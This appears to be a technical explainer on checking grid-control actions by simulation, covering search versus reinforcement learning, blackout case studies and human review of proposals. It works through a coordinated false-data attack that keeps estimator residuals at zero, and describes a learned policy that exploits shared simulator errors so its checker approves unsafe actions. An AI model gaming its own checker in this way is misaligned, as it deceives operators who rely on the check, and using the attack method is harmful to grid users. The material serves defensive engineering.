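Comparing several candidates is useful because operators may prefer a simpler remedy. On the second grid, the best topology used two splits and two disconnections and left 905 MW of overload. Another used only two disconnections and left 918 MW. Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to choose the simpler one, since the difference in overload barely exceeds typical forecast errors and every extra switching action adds risk.

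In three minutes, the program evaluated 768,064 topologies on the larger grid. The first batch of 64 contained no improvement, but the best score improved greatly within the first 10,000. On both grids, the best score stopped improving about a quarter of the way through the run. AC validation of the candidates is now the slowest remaining step. A learned policy might supply better starting points, but the team did not test this.

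### Computing cost and ways to reduce it

Testing ten candidates on a grid with 186 lines, with every line in service (N-0) and after the loss of each line, requires 10 × 187 = 1,870 power flows. If each takes 10 milliseconds, the calculation takes about 19 seconds, well within a five-minute interval.

Simulating all 2,030 actions at N-0 would take about 20 seconds, but testing them all at N-1 would require 379,610 power flows and take more than an hour. A controller that uses a learned ranking to pick the ten most promising actions can run a full N-1 test on those ten in the time it takes to simulate every action at N-0.

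Larger grids need more outage cases, and each power flow takes longer. On Titz and colleagues' British model, one candidate takes about 21 seconds on one processor core, so ten would take about three and a half minutes. Since the outage cases are independent, several cores can run them in parallel.

DC solvers save far more time by reusing earlier calculations. They first compute power transfer distribution factors, which give the change in each line's flow when one more megawatt enters the grid at a given node. In the three-node grid, each megawatt that A generates for C adds 0.4 MW to each direct line, and each megawatt from B adds 0.2 MW. With 130 MW from A and 30 MW from B, each direct line carries 0.4 × 130 + 0.2 × 30 = 58 MW, as before. Outage factors then give the flows after each line loss, so the program doesn't have to solve the network equations again.

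A substation split changes the factors, but a small correction to the existing table is enough to update them. Westerbeck and colleagues run these calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Their three-minute run averaged about 4,300 topologies per second, each with 752 outage cases, or roughly 3.2 million cases per second. (They also claim tens of thousands of topologies per second, which this run did not reach.)

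Contingency screening, such as their optimiser's first round of 20 outages, reduces the number of slower AC calculations. It can pick the same winner as the full test when candidates are ranked by worst-case loading, because testing more outages can only raise a candidate's worst loading. Once one candidate has passed the full list with a worst loading of 95 per cent, the program can drop any candidate that reached 96 per cent in its first 20 outages. On the 186-line grid, the first round for ten candidates takes 210 power flows. If finishing the list for the leading candidate is enough to eliminate the others, the total is 376 power flows, or about four seconds, instead of 1,870.

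A learned substitute for the simulator, such as the 2021 winner's network, can make the early search even faster. If it rates an action too highly, the final simulation can reveal the mistake, though this wastes some time, but the simulator may never test a good action that was rated too low. Adding a few lower-ranked or random actions to the shortlist would help engineers find out how often this happens.

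### How much RL adds once the simulator decides

Lehna and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the robustness test from the 2020 competition. They improved a rule-based agent in two stages, then trained an RL agent on the same enlarged set of 508 actions. They averaged the scores over 30 random seeds, each covering 24 scenarios.

| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Original rule-based agent | 38.44 |
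| With 300 extra actions from an N-1 search | 41.88 |
| With those actions and a return to the original topology when loading is low | 48.90 |
| RL agent with the same actions and rule | 49.12 |

Returning to the original topology added 7 points, while replacing the rule-based choice with RL added 0.22. The team's significance test gave a p-value of 0.85, so there is no evidence that RL made a real difference to the score. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the 95 per cent range for the effect of RL is about −2 to +2.5 points. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not one as large as the gain from returning to the original topology.

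The RL agent was also a hybrid, which checked its ranked list of actions in order until it found a suitable one and used a rule to reconnect lines. Lehna and colleagues conclude that simulating actions before taking them and reconnecting lines account for much of the score, and that success depends heavily on having the right set of actions.

The RL agent was clearly faster because it used its ranking to find a suitable action sooner. In one July week, it also stayed closer to the original topology, while the rule-based agent repeatedly changed the grid, possibly because loading stayed close to its 90 per cent threshold. This difference is useful for operators who want to limit switching, but it comes from a single run.

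The original competition entry had suggested a larger role for RL, scoring 52.42 compared with 44.69 for its rule-based counterpart. But when Lehna and colleagues ran the original RL agent on a newer version of Grid2Op, it performed poorly on all 30 seeds, even with its proposals checked by simulation, so they left it out of their comparison.

Other ways of learning can also produce a good ranking. On the 2022 grid, the imitation-trained graph network scored 43.84 without the N-1 step, while two agents that used RL scored 39.40 and 41.81. The researchers had first fixed a software problem that made the simulator reject an entire action if it included a disconnected line. This fix alone raised one RL agent's score by 2.3 points, about four times the apparent gain from the N-1 step.

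In these tests, a good action list, working software and a few operating rules mattered more than the choice between RL and search. An engineer can therefore start by using simulation to search a curated list of actions, and add a learned ranking if the search takes too long. RL may offer more on large grids where good remedies need long sequences of actions, but these studies do not test it there against a search program with the same actions and computing time.

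## How a simulation check goes wrong

Whether a controller finds its actions by learning or by search, the decision to execute one depends on a simulation. If the simulation starts from the wrong data or omits something important, the check can pass an action that endangers the grid. Three large disturbances, in North America in 2003, in south-eastern Europe in 2021 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, illustrate this problem. No learned controller caused any of them, but operators relied on the same kind of calculation, and investigators later worked out much of what it had missed.

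### A wrong picture of the present grid

Every check starts from a state estimate. The usual estimator looks for the state x that minimises

the sum, over all measurements i, of ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

where zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading that the grid model gives for state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) that remains after the best fit is called the residual. Large residuals mean that the readings and the model disagree, often because a switch is open in reality and closed in the model.

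Suppose line A–B in the three-node grid is out of service, but the model has it in service. With all 160 MW coming from A, the meters show 80 MW on each direct line and nothing on the route through B. The model would put 64 MW on each direct line and 32 MW on the route through B, and no set of voltage angles in it fits the readings. If the program checked the 30 MW redispatch despite this mismatch, it would predict a loading of 97 per cent after the loss of a direct line. The true figure is 130 per cent, because the remaining direct line would carry everything that A generates.

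Residuals don't always reveal a wrong switch status. If B generates exactly a third of the 160 MW, the angles at A and B are equal, so A–B carries no power and the readings are the same whether or not it is in service. But if one direct line is lost, the other would carry 89 MW with A–B in service and 107 MW without it. When the status of a switch is in doubt, the program should run the check with the switch open and again with it closed, and pass the action only if both runs pass.

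On 14 August 2003, wrong line statuses disabled a check for most of the afternoon. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes what happened at MISO, the reliability coordinator for an area that included the Ohio utility FirstEnergy. MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied the starting point for its contingency analysis. At about 12:15 the estimator's solution had an unacceptable mismatch, because a line was out of service and MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have passed the line's status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good contingency analysis by 13:07, but he had switched off the five-minute trigger while troubleshooting and forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

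Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because a second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02, and its status wasn't automatically linked to the estimator either. A MISO operator mistakenly said that the line was in service, so an engineer kept trying to fit the readings to the wrong model until about 15:29. The contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41, and the tools were back in automatic operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

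MISO therefore had no valid N-1 result between 13:07 and 15:41. During that time FirstEnergy lost the 597 MW generating unit Eastlake 5 and then the Harding–Chamberlin line. The investigators' simulations show that after the second loss, at 15:05, some further single outages would have loaded lines beyond their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy did not discover this, because it did not routinely run contingency analysis and ran none after either loss. Its alarm software had also failed shortly after 14:14, and for over an hour nobody in its control room realised that the computers were not working properly.

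The Task Force found that losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area. The line mattered only because its wrong status stopped the estimator from solving. An engineer who ranks data by electrical importance would therefore have given this line a low priority, even though the check depended on its status being correct.

In 2003 the calculation mostly produced no verdict, a kind of failure that is fairly easy to guard against. The program can attach the time of the last good state estimate to every verdict and fail any action if the estimate is too old or its residuals are too large. A separate program should raise an alarm if the check stops running. FirstEnergy's system had nothing to warn operators that its alarms had failed.

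### Corrupted measurements

A faulty meter's readings are usually inconsistent with those of neighbouring meters, so the estimator can find the fault. An attacker who can change many readings at once can avoid detection by keeping them consistent with each other.

Suppose demand in the three-node grid is 170 MW and the 30 MW shift to B is in place. The grid fails N-1, because the loss of one direct line would put 103 MW on the other. If an attacker lowers the reading on one direct line from 62 MW to 58 MW, the meters show 140 MW generated at A and only 136 MW leaving it, and the mismatch gives the change away. But the attacker could also lower the other readings to match:

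| Reading | True value (MW) | False value (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation at A | 140 | 130 |
| Each direct line | 62 | 58 |
| A–B | 16 | 14 |
| B–C | 46 | 44 |
| Demand at C | 170 | 160 |

The false readings fit the DC model, so every residual is zero and the check predicts 97 per cent. A policy that reads the same data would also act as if demand were 160 MW, so its agreement with the check doesn't make the prediction more trustworthy.

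The attacker needs to know the grid model and reach all the relevant meters, so securing some of them can prevent the attack. The DC model of this grid has two unknown angles. If engineers secure two meters whose readings together determine both angles, no false set of readings can agree with those meters and also fit a different state. On a large grid this takes many more meters. A cheaper precaution is to compare the estimate with data from another source, such as the demand forecast or a neighbouring operator's readings of the shared lines. An unexplained jump of 10 MW between two estimates is also a reason to hold back an action until someone has looked into the jump.

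### Forecast error and the size of the margin

The check can be wrong even when the estimate is perfect, because the action takes effect later, when demand may have changed. If demand is 160 MW, a redispatch of 30 MW passes N-1, with the surviving direct line at 97 per cent of its 100 MW limit after the fault. If demand turns out to be 170 MW, that line would carry (2 × 170 − 30)/3 = 103.3 MW. A redispatch of 40 MW would bring this down to exactly 100 MW.

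The size of the margin follows from the same formula, in which each extra megawatt of demand adds two-thirds of a megawatt to the flow. If the operator wants to tolerate an error of e megawatts, the threshold has to be

100 − ⅔ × e

For e = 10, this is 93.3 per cent. With a forecast of 160 MW, the controller must move at least 40 MW to meet that threshold, which agrees with the direct calculation. In general, the margin on a line is k × e, where k is the extra flow on that line for each extra megawatt of demand.

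The value of k depends on the line and on what is out of service. For a direct line, it is 0.4 with the whole grid in service and two-thirds after the loss of the other direct line. If A–B is open as well, it is 1. The same 10 MW error therefore requires margins of 4, 6.7 and 10 MW. A uniform margin of 5 per cent would be too wide in the first case and too narrow in the other two. The program can compute k for each line and contingency, or repeat the power flows with demand raised by e.

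To choose e, engineers can compare past forecasts with the demand that followed. Even if demand exceeds the forecast by more than e in only one five-minute interval out of 1,000, that happens about 105 times a year, though it only causes an overload if the grid is near its limit at the time. When several forecasts can be wrong together, the cautious rule is to add their k × e terms. A common alternative is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller margin but assumes the errors are independent.

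Evidence from a real grid suggests caution about that assumption. After the continental European grid split in two on 8 January 2021, a regional coordination centre compared that afternoon's intraday forecast with a snapshot of the grid at 14:00. The main investigation report, ENTSO-E (2021), gives both forecast and real loading in 23 entries for lines and transformers. The real loading was higher in every entry, by about 14 percentage points on average and 35 in the worst case. Most of these elements were listed because they were heavily loaded in reality, so the average overstates the typical error. But a check has to get these elements right, and underestimating their loading is the dangerous kind of error. A threshold of 90 per cent leaves a margin of 10 percentage points, which would not have covered the average gap.

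Engineers can find such errors by comparing each prediction in the log with the loading that followed. Random errors should fall on both sides of zero. If the real loading is usually higher than predicted, the forecast is biased, and correcting the bias is better than widening the margin for every action.

### A contingency missing from the list

The 2021 split began at Ernestinovo, a Croatian substation with two busbars. The switch connecting them, called a busbar coupler, was carrying a large share of the power flowing from south-eastern to north-western Europe. A relay was set to open the coupler if the current through it stayed above 2,080 amperes for five seconds.

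The coupler was not in the automatic security calculation. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the investigators' summary, explains that the Croatian operator HOPS modelled the two busbars as a single node in the grid models it shared with others. This left out the coupler, so the models could not predict its current. HOPS also did not include the loss of the coupler in its contingency list, either in the forecasts or in the analysis its control room ran every minute.

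The investigators later added the coupler to the models and repeated the calculations for 13:30, about half an hour before the split. The table shows the loading on the coupler after the loss of Novi Sad–Subotica, a Serbian line that carried much of the same power flow, and the loading on that line after the loss of the coupler.

| Model | Line, after loss of the coupler | Coupler, after loss of the line |
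|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead forecast | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Intraday forecast | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| HOPS control-room model, real-time data | 127.4% | 128.6% |

Adding the coupler to the list would not have been enough, because both forecasts would still have shown its loss as safe. Only the control-room model would have shown a problem, and partly by mistake. It covered little more than HOPS's own surroundings, and after the loss of the line it sent almost all of that line's power through Ernestinovo, which ENTSO-E calls unrealistic. But the danger was real, since a wider-area calculation on the 14:00 snapshot put the Serbian line at 114 per cent after the loss of the coupler.

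HOPS's dispatchers worked out one case by hand. Using the intraday forecast, they found that the loss of Novi Sad–Subotica would raise the coupler's current to 1,930 A, 150 A below the relay setting. The forecast current for 13:30 was 1,517 A and the measured current was 1,664 A, which the dispatchers considered close enough to trust the forecast. But adding the 147 A difference to their result gives 2,077 A, only 3 A below the setting. This sum is crude because it assumes that the error would stay the same after a fault, but it would have shown that the forecast error had used up almost all of the margin.

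The current rose after 14:00, and the coupler opened on its own at 14:04:26, before any line had failed. Its flow moved to two transformers in the substation, which tripped about two seconds later, and the Novi Sad–Subotica line tripped some 20 seconds after that. An N-1 list would therefore have shown the danger but not the series of failures that followed.

ENTSO-E accepts that leaving couplers off the list is usually reasonable because they rarely fail. The coupler at Ernestinovo was an exception because its relay was set to open it whenever the flow became too high. The report recommends that operators list every element with this kind of protection if its loss could affect a neighbouring country. It also recommends modelling couplers as lines with very low impedance, as several operators already do.

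The warning sign in 2021 was that the coupler set off more than 50 alarms between 12:00 and 13:00, while no automatic N-1 calculation simulated its loading. A program can look for elements missing from the simulation by comparing the register of protection relays with the elements in the model and on the contingency list. This check is especially important for a controller that reconfigures substations, because its actions can change how much current flows through a coupler.

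### Physics that the model leaves out

The loss of the Serbian line also exposed a limit of steady-state calculations. In the simplest model of two regions joined by a long corridor, the power transferred is proportional to the sine of the difference between their voltage angles, so it peaks when the difference is 90 degrees. Beyond that point, a larger difference transfers less power, so the angles separate at an increasing rate and the regions lose their common frequency. This is called angular instability.

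Before the coupler opened, the angle between Switzerland and the eastern part of the grid was already close to 90 degrees. When Novi Sad–Subotica tripped, the grid could no longer recover, and the remaining connections tripped within seconds. In the intraday forecast, the highest loading was about 99 per cent even with both the coupler and this line lost, so a check of line limits would have passed that state. The forecast loadings were too low and the calculation left out the loss of the two transformers, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of the missing physics. But even with correct loadings, a check of thermal limits doesn't test the angle between two regions.

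The power-flow solution already contains the angles, so a program can test them with very little extra computation. Choosing the limit is harder and requires dynamic studies done in advance. ENTSO-E recommends assessing the stability margin of critical corridors during both planning and real-time operation, and turning the results of dynamic studies into concrete instructions for operators.

According to the briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first of its kind on the European grid to result from overvoltage. About 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. These generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its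 alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, gives the clearest statement of what the simulations assumed. It says that it made the required calculations that day, as on any other, and always assumed that all generating units met the technical rules. It also says that the plants required to regulate voltage did not absorb reactive power as they should have. This account serves Red Eléctrica's interests because it blames the generators. The expert panel supports part of it, finding that voltage control by conventional plants was not effective and that some plants did not follow the requirements. But the panel also found weaknesses in the rules, which did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond and set no economic consequence for missing the target.

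An AC power flow can contain the same error. Solvers commonly assume that a large generator holds its voltage at a set value by absorbing as much reactive power as necessary, up to a limit. If the simulated plant absorbs 100 Mvar but the real plant absorbs only 40, the other 60 Mvar stay on the grid and raise the real voltage, while the simulated voltage remains at the set value.

Many of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power changed in proportion to their output. If such a plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 Mvar, cutting it to 50 MW reduces its absorption to 10 Mvar, regardless of the voltage. A redispatch that cuts these plants' output to relieve a line can therefore raise the voltage. The simulation will show this rise only if it models these plants differently from those that regulate voltage.

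Spain also had very little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants disconnect. The upper limit on its 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien writes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts. A predicted voltage of 434 kilovolts would pass a check against the official limit, but plants could disconnect if the actual voltage were one kilovolt higher. As with line loading, engineers should set the threshold below the lowest disconnection voltage by the error they want to tolerate. They need the plants' actual settings to do this, because the panel found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Small rooftop-scale generators also disconnected.

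A simulation check can go wrong by relying on remedies that are not available in time. Operators in Spain controlled voltage partly by manually connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest fast enough. A simulation that treated all of it as available would have overestimated their ability to control the voltage.

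Engineers can detect these errors before an emergency by comparing each plant's measured reactive power with the model's value whenever the voltage changes. Missing dynamics are harder to detect. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that engineers had too few synchronised measurements to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. Without those measurements, they cannot test whether a dynamic model would have reproduced the oscillations.

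### Verdicts that arrive too late

A correct simulation result can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. At Ernestinovo, the current through the coupler rose from 1,736 A to 1,931 A in the 59 seconds after 14:00. That 195 A increase is about 9 per cent of the relay setting, so a one-minute delay could use up most of a 10 per cent margin.

Between 14:01 and 14:04, staff in three control centres discussed the alarm. They found a promising way to relieve the coupler by moving a line from one busbar to the other. They ran no N-1 calculation that included the loss of the coupler, because changing the model by hand would have taken too long. The coupler opened before they could move the line. The last current on their screens was 1,922 A, although the relay had already measured more than 2,080 A. The substation sent most readings every four seconds, and the display refreshed every ten.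 ENTSO-E concludes that this delay did not decide the outcome, because the final increase was too fast for anyone to react to, but that the operators should have allowed for the delay earlier.

If a flow can rise by r per minute and the data are t minutes old when the action takes effect, the margin must increase by r × t. At the rate seen at Ernestinovo, a two-minute delay would require an extra 390 A, or 19 per cent of the relay setting. The delay includes the time for measurement, simulation, approval and switching, so a faster check permits a smaller margin. Each result should also have an expiry time, after which the program repeats the check before executing the action. If stale data are causing errors, the log will show a gap between predicted and actual loading that grows with the age of the data.

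### Dead ends several steps later

An action can also pass because the simulation covers too short a period. Suppose demand in the three-node grid is 95 MW, and the controller opens A–B to relieve a line elsewhere. The action passes N-1, since losing one direct line would put 95 MW on the other. Demand then rises by 8 MW in each five-minute interval, and the rules require the controller to wait three intervals before switching A–B again. If one direct line failed, the other would carry 103 MW after the first interval, 111 MW after the second and 119 MW after the third. Closing A–B would solve the problem at once, but the controller isn't allowed to close it for most of those 15 minutes.

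With all lines in service, each direct line carries less than 60 MW throughout, so a log of present loadings looks normal. A better warning sign is a fall in the number of actions that would still pass. The program can keep a short list of standard remedies and test them after each simulated action. If five remedies would work now and only one would work after the action, the action has made it harder to return the grid to safe operation.

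The simulation should cover at least the full waiting time of any equipment that the action switches. A simulated backup plan, as described for shields, gives protection beyond that period.

### Neighbouring operators acting at the same time

Two proposed actions can each pass a correct check and still fail in combination. Suppose demand in the three-node grid is 160 MW and B generates 40 MW, so the surviving direct line would carry 93.3 MW after a fault. One operator proposes to cut B's output by 20 MW, which would raise the line's load to (320 − 20)/3 = 100 MW and just passes. A neighbouring operator proposes to switch a line in a way that adds 10 MW of demand at C, which would raise the load to (340 − 40)/3 = 100 MW and also passes. If both go ahead, the line would carry (340 − 20)/3 = 106.7 MW, because both actions use the same 6.7 MW of spare capacity.

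Something similar happened on a small scale before the 2021 split. That morning, operators agreed to reduce the flow on a direct-current cable from Montenegro to Italy because they had identified no N-1 problems. The change sent an extra 223 MW through the alternating-current grid. By 14:00 the diverted flow was rising to 300 MW, of which about 80 MW passed through Ernestinovo. ENTSO-E considers this only a minor part of the unexpected flow on the coupler, but it shows that an action hundreds of kilometres away can use up capacity another operator is counting on.

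Two regional centres provided security analysis for the affected countries, and they had no formal daily routine for coordinating their results. One of them, TSCNET, learned of the split only after its forecast model for 14:30 failed to converge and its operator contacted HOPS.

Learned controllers could make it harder for grid operators to coordinate. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a working paper in which its researchers simulated a power grid thousands of times, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI. The grid performed well at first but began to decline once a critical mass of operators used AI. Those operators chose from a much wider range of actions, and the operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to their unexpected moves.

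RAND's article doesn't quantify the critical mass or the decline, or report whether the simulated operators checked their actions first. The result is therefore a reason to test several controllers together, but it doesn't establish how many a grid can accommodate. The explanation is still plausible, because every operator's forecast includes an assumption about what the neighbours will do, and a wider range of possible actions makes that assumption less reliable.

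The remedy is to have operators reserve spare capacity on shared lines. Before acting, a controller would send its proposed action to the neighbours whose flows it would change, and they would include it in their own models until it took effect or expired. A simpler rule allows only one action at a time within an area, but this delays responses, which matters when two lines are overloading at once. If operators do neither, the problem appears as sudden changes in flow that don't match any local action or change in demand.

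### When the policy and the check share a simulator

All these failures are harder to detect when the policy was trained on the same simulator that later checks it. Suppose the grid database lists the reactance of line B–C at half its true value. The check predicts that moving 30 MW to B will leave the surviving direct line at 97 per cent after a fault. On the real grid, the line would carry 112.5 MW. During training, the same error makes moving generation to B look more effective than it is, so the policy earns reward for doing it often. Each time the policy proposes the move, the check repeats the error and approves the move.

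Random errors cause a similar problem, because a policy selects the actions that look best. If 100 actions would all produce a true loading of 100 per cent, and the simulator's error for each is independent and typically about 3 percentage points, the lowest prediction will be about 92.5 per cent on average. A policy that has learned to choose by these predictions will propose that action. A check on the same simulator will give 92.5 per cent again, so the action will pass a threshold of 95 per cent. A second simulator with independent errors of the same size would pass it only about one time in 20.

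Westerbeck and colleagues could detect this kind of selection because they checked their DC results with an AC analysis. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* includes no such comparison. Malik used Grid2Op to train the policy, run the shield and measure the results, so the experiments could not reveal an error common to all three steps. Marchesini and colleagues say more realistic simulators are a necessary next step before deployment.

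Using a different solver for the check catches only solver errors. If both programs read the same wrong reactance from the same file, both will give the same wrong answer. An independent check needs its own data where possible, such as line parameters calculated from measured flows. The two models will sometimes give different results, as HOPS's forecast and control-room models did by 34 percentage points on the coupler. The program should then fail the action and alert an engineer, because at least one model is wrong.

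Measurements from the real grid provide the best test for exploitation. After each executed action, the program can subtract the predicted loading from the measured loading, then do the same for intervals in which the controller did nothing. If the average difference is zero for the idle intervals but 5 points for the policy's actions, the policy is probably favouring actions for which the simulator underestimates loading. A wider margin would only hide this for a while, since with further training the policy could learn to choose actions with larger errors. Engineers should correct the model, then retrain the policy on it.

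## Putting checked proposals before a human operator

An operator often knows things that the grid model leaves out, such as that a crew is working at a substation or that a plant has been slow to respond all week. The operator can use this knowledge to catch some of the errors that a simulation check misses. But reviewing a proposal takes time and requires more information than the word "passed".

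### Who acts, and how much time they have

Software can put a proposal to an operator in three ways, which differ most in what happens if the operator doesn't respond:

- With advice, the software lists one or more options, and the operator chooses one and issues the commands. If the operator ignores the list, nothing happens.
- With action after approval, the software prepares the commands and sends them once the operator agrees. A proposal that gets no answer expires.
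- With automatic action and a right to intervene, the software announces an action and carries it out after a short delay. If the operator doesn't respond, the action goes ahead.

Marot and colleagues use a scale from public transport that runs from manual operation without automatic protection (grade 0) to unattended operation (grade 4). The assistant they envisage for RTE is closest to grade 2, semi-automatic operation, and leaves operators responsible for the grid. In *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, Marot (2022) rules out letting the competition agents act alone because they are far from perfect and operators would not trust them.

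Which arrangement fits depends on how long the operator has to think:

time to decide = time until the limit − time for the check − time for the action

Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 15 minutes and the check takes 30 seconds. The operator has 13½ minutes to decide if the remedy is a switching action that takes one minute, but only 4½ if it is a redispatch that takes ten. In practice there may be less time, because operators have to contact the power producers and wait for their answers. Koster observed this at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT (*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, 2025). Even a switching action can require a call to substation staff to make sure nobody is in danger.

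Advice suits planning for the next day, when operators have hours to compare options, while approval of a prepared action suits problems that develop over minutes. When a fault needs a response within seconds, only automatic equipment is fast enough, but an operator can approve the response beforehand. For example, during a quiet hour the operator might study and approve a plan to split a particular substation if a particular line trips. Software then repeats the simulation check every few minutes and withdraws the plan if it fails. At Ernestinovo in 2021, the coupler opened while three control centres were still discussing a remedy. Such a plan could have avoided that delay, but only if the model had included the coupler.

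An operator who has the right to intervene may not be ready to use it. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes the "out-of-the-loop" effect, in which people who supervise a system that rarely fails stop following it closely. When they have to step in, they don't know what the problem is or where. Relying on an operator to intervene is therefore safest for small actions that are easy to reverse.

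### Warning the operator before a failure

The 2021 L2RPN competition tested a possible remedy for this effect. Each agent ran the simulated grid by itself but could raise an alarm when it was likely to fail, so that a person could take over. To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave the imaginary operator a limited attention budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units per day up to a maximum of three. Starting from a full budget, an agent could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

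An alarm counted as valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the organisers judged long enough for an operator to study a more complex remedy. The agent also had to say in which of three regions the trouble would start. A week without a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. For a valid alarm m minutes ahead, the paper gives

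score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. (The published scores actually fit a more generous formula, in which the fraction is squared. An alarm 45 minutes ahead in the wrong region earned 56 points, not the 40 that the printed formula gives.)

The two best agents each failed eight weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm, between 15 and 45 minutes before the blackout, in five of its failures, and the runner-up did so in four. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right region, which is no better than guessing. In six of the other seven failures, the agent's alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget.

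Some of the good timing was also luck. In two of the weeks in which both agents failed, they had used up their alarm budgets and would probably have raised another alarm closer to the blackout if they had been able to.

The organisers then tested simple alarm rules of their own on 24 month-long scenarios. The first rule raised an alarm if a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second added an N-1 simulation of the lines that the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if any predicted loading exceeded a threshold. They paired each rule separately with a passive agent that did nothing and an active one that searched for remedies by simulation. Neither agent completed any scenario, so there were 24 failures to predict in each case.

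| Agent | Valid alarms, first rule | Valid alarms with N-1 simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Active | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

N-1 simulation helped the passive agent much more than the active one. The passive agent does not relieve overloads, so a predicted overload is a good sign of a coming blackout. An active agent clears many overloads itself, so the same rule wastes alarms on problems the agent then solves, and the alarm budget is empty when a real failure approaches. The remaining failures are also harder to predict, since the agent has already dealt with the simple cases.

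As any controller with a simulation check improves, a predicted overload becomes a weaker sign that the controller will fail. A more useful alarm would also simulate the controller's response to each outage, and warn the operator only if no available action would pass the check. The organisers propose training a model to raise the alarms instead, but had not tested one on its own.

No real operators took part, and the alarms had no effect on the simulated grid. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent can predict its own failure. It did not test whether a dispatcher could save the grid when given a warning 35 minutes ahead, probably for the wrong region.

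### What the operator needs to see

A useful display starts with predicted loadings before and after the action. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing power-flow results for the grid at three points: before any action, after the topology action alone, and after the topology action together with any redispatch or other remedy. Each result should include N-0 and the worst N-1 case.

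The middle result can reveal a useless switching action. Suppose software proposes to open line A–B in the three-node grid and also move 60 MW of generation to B. With both changes, if one direct line failed, the other would carry 100 MW, just within its limit. But opening A–B by itself would raise that load from 107 to 160 MW, and moving the generation by itself would lower it to 87 MW. An operator who saw only the combined result could not tell that the switching does harm.

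Alternatives belong on the same screen, together with the contingency that limits each of them. For the three-node grid with a forecast demand of 160 MW, a short comparison might look like this:

| Option | Highest loading, N-0 | Loading after the worst contingency (loss of a direct line) | Highest demand at which it passes N-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 64% | 107% | 150 MW |
| Move 30 MW to B | 58% | 97% | 165 MW |
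| Move 40 MW to B | 56% | 93% | 170 MW |

The last column gives the margin as the amount by which demand can exceed the forecast, which an operator can judge from experience. Moving 30 MW passes only if the excess is no more than 5 MW. An operator who knows that the forecast has been 8 MW too low all morning would choose 40 MW.

That judgement also depends on the age of the data. Koster found that TenneT ran its forecasts only every one to three hours, and that operators thought this limited their use in real time. A proposal can combine a state estimate from 30 seconds ago with a forecast from two hours ago, so the screen should show both times. It should also show when the result of the check expires.

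Finally, the operator needs to know what the check didn't test. Gardner and colleagues list 14 constraints that a topology action must meet in practice. Optimisation software can directly include only four of them: current and voltage limits, the same limits on neighbouring grids, grid connectedness and planned equipment outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, stability, the order of switching, wear on the switches and whether staff are available. If the display lists the untested constraints beside the check's result, the operator can concentrate on those.

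A case study by Gardner and colleagues shows how a person can simplify an optimiser's plan. Their optimiser planned 12 hours of operation on a 120-node test grid and cut its cost measure by 47 per cent, but the plan needed 76 topology actions. In the second half of the period, the plan switched between two similar topologies in most hours. Someone using the prototype interface could keep one topology for those hours, which raised the cost measure by at most 0.5 per cent. The researchers demonstrated this themselves rather than in a trial with control-room staff. The prototype also couldn't yet show loadings after the worst contingency, which a dispatcher would need to see before approving the result.

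All this information can overwhelm an operator during an emergency. Koster found that operators under pressure sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading, and that extra strategic information hindered them. The first screen should therefore show only a few lines, with the full contingency results available in one click.

### How operators work now

Koster's thesis is one of the few direct accounts of this work. He observed eight operators in TenneT's control room for the 110- and 150-kilovolt grid during the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next. He talked to four of them between tasks.

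In one event, the operator saw a line's loading reach 110 per cent although the forecast had shown no congestion. He held off acting and looked for nearby equipment that could help. When the loading reached 120 per cent and set off alarms, he worked out two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the control room's contingency study, but neither solved the problem.

Operators also accept some risks that a strict check would block. According to Koster, they may temporarily allow a loading of 100 to 120 per cent in the N-1 case, depending partly on how well the line or cable can cool. A shield that blocks every action leading to a loading above 100 per cent will sometimes block what an experienced dispatcher would do. Engineers should agree with operators beforehand on which temporary limits the check may use, because arguing about them during an overload wastes time.

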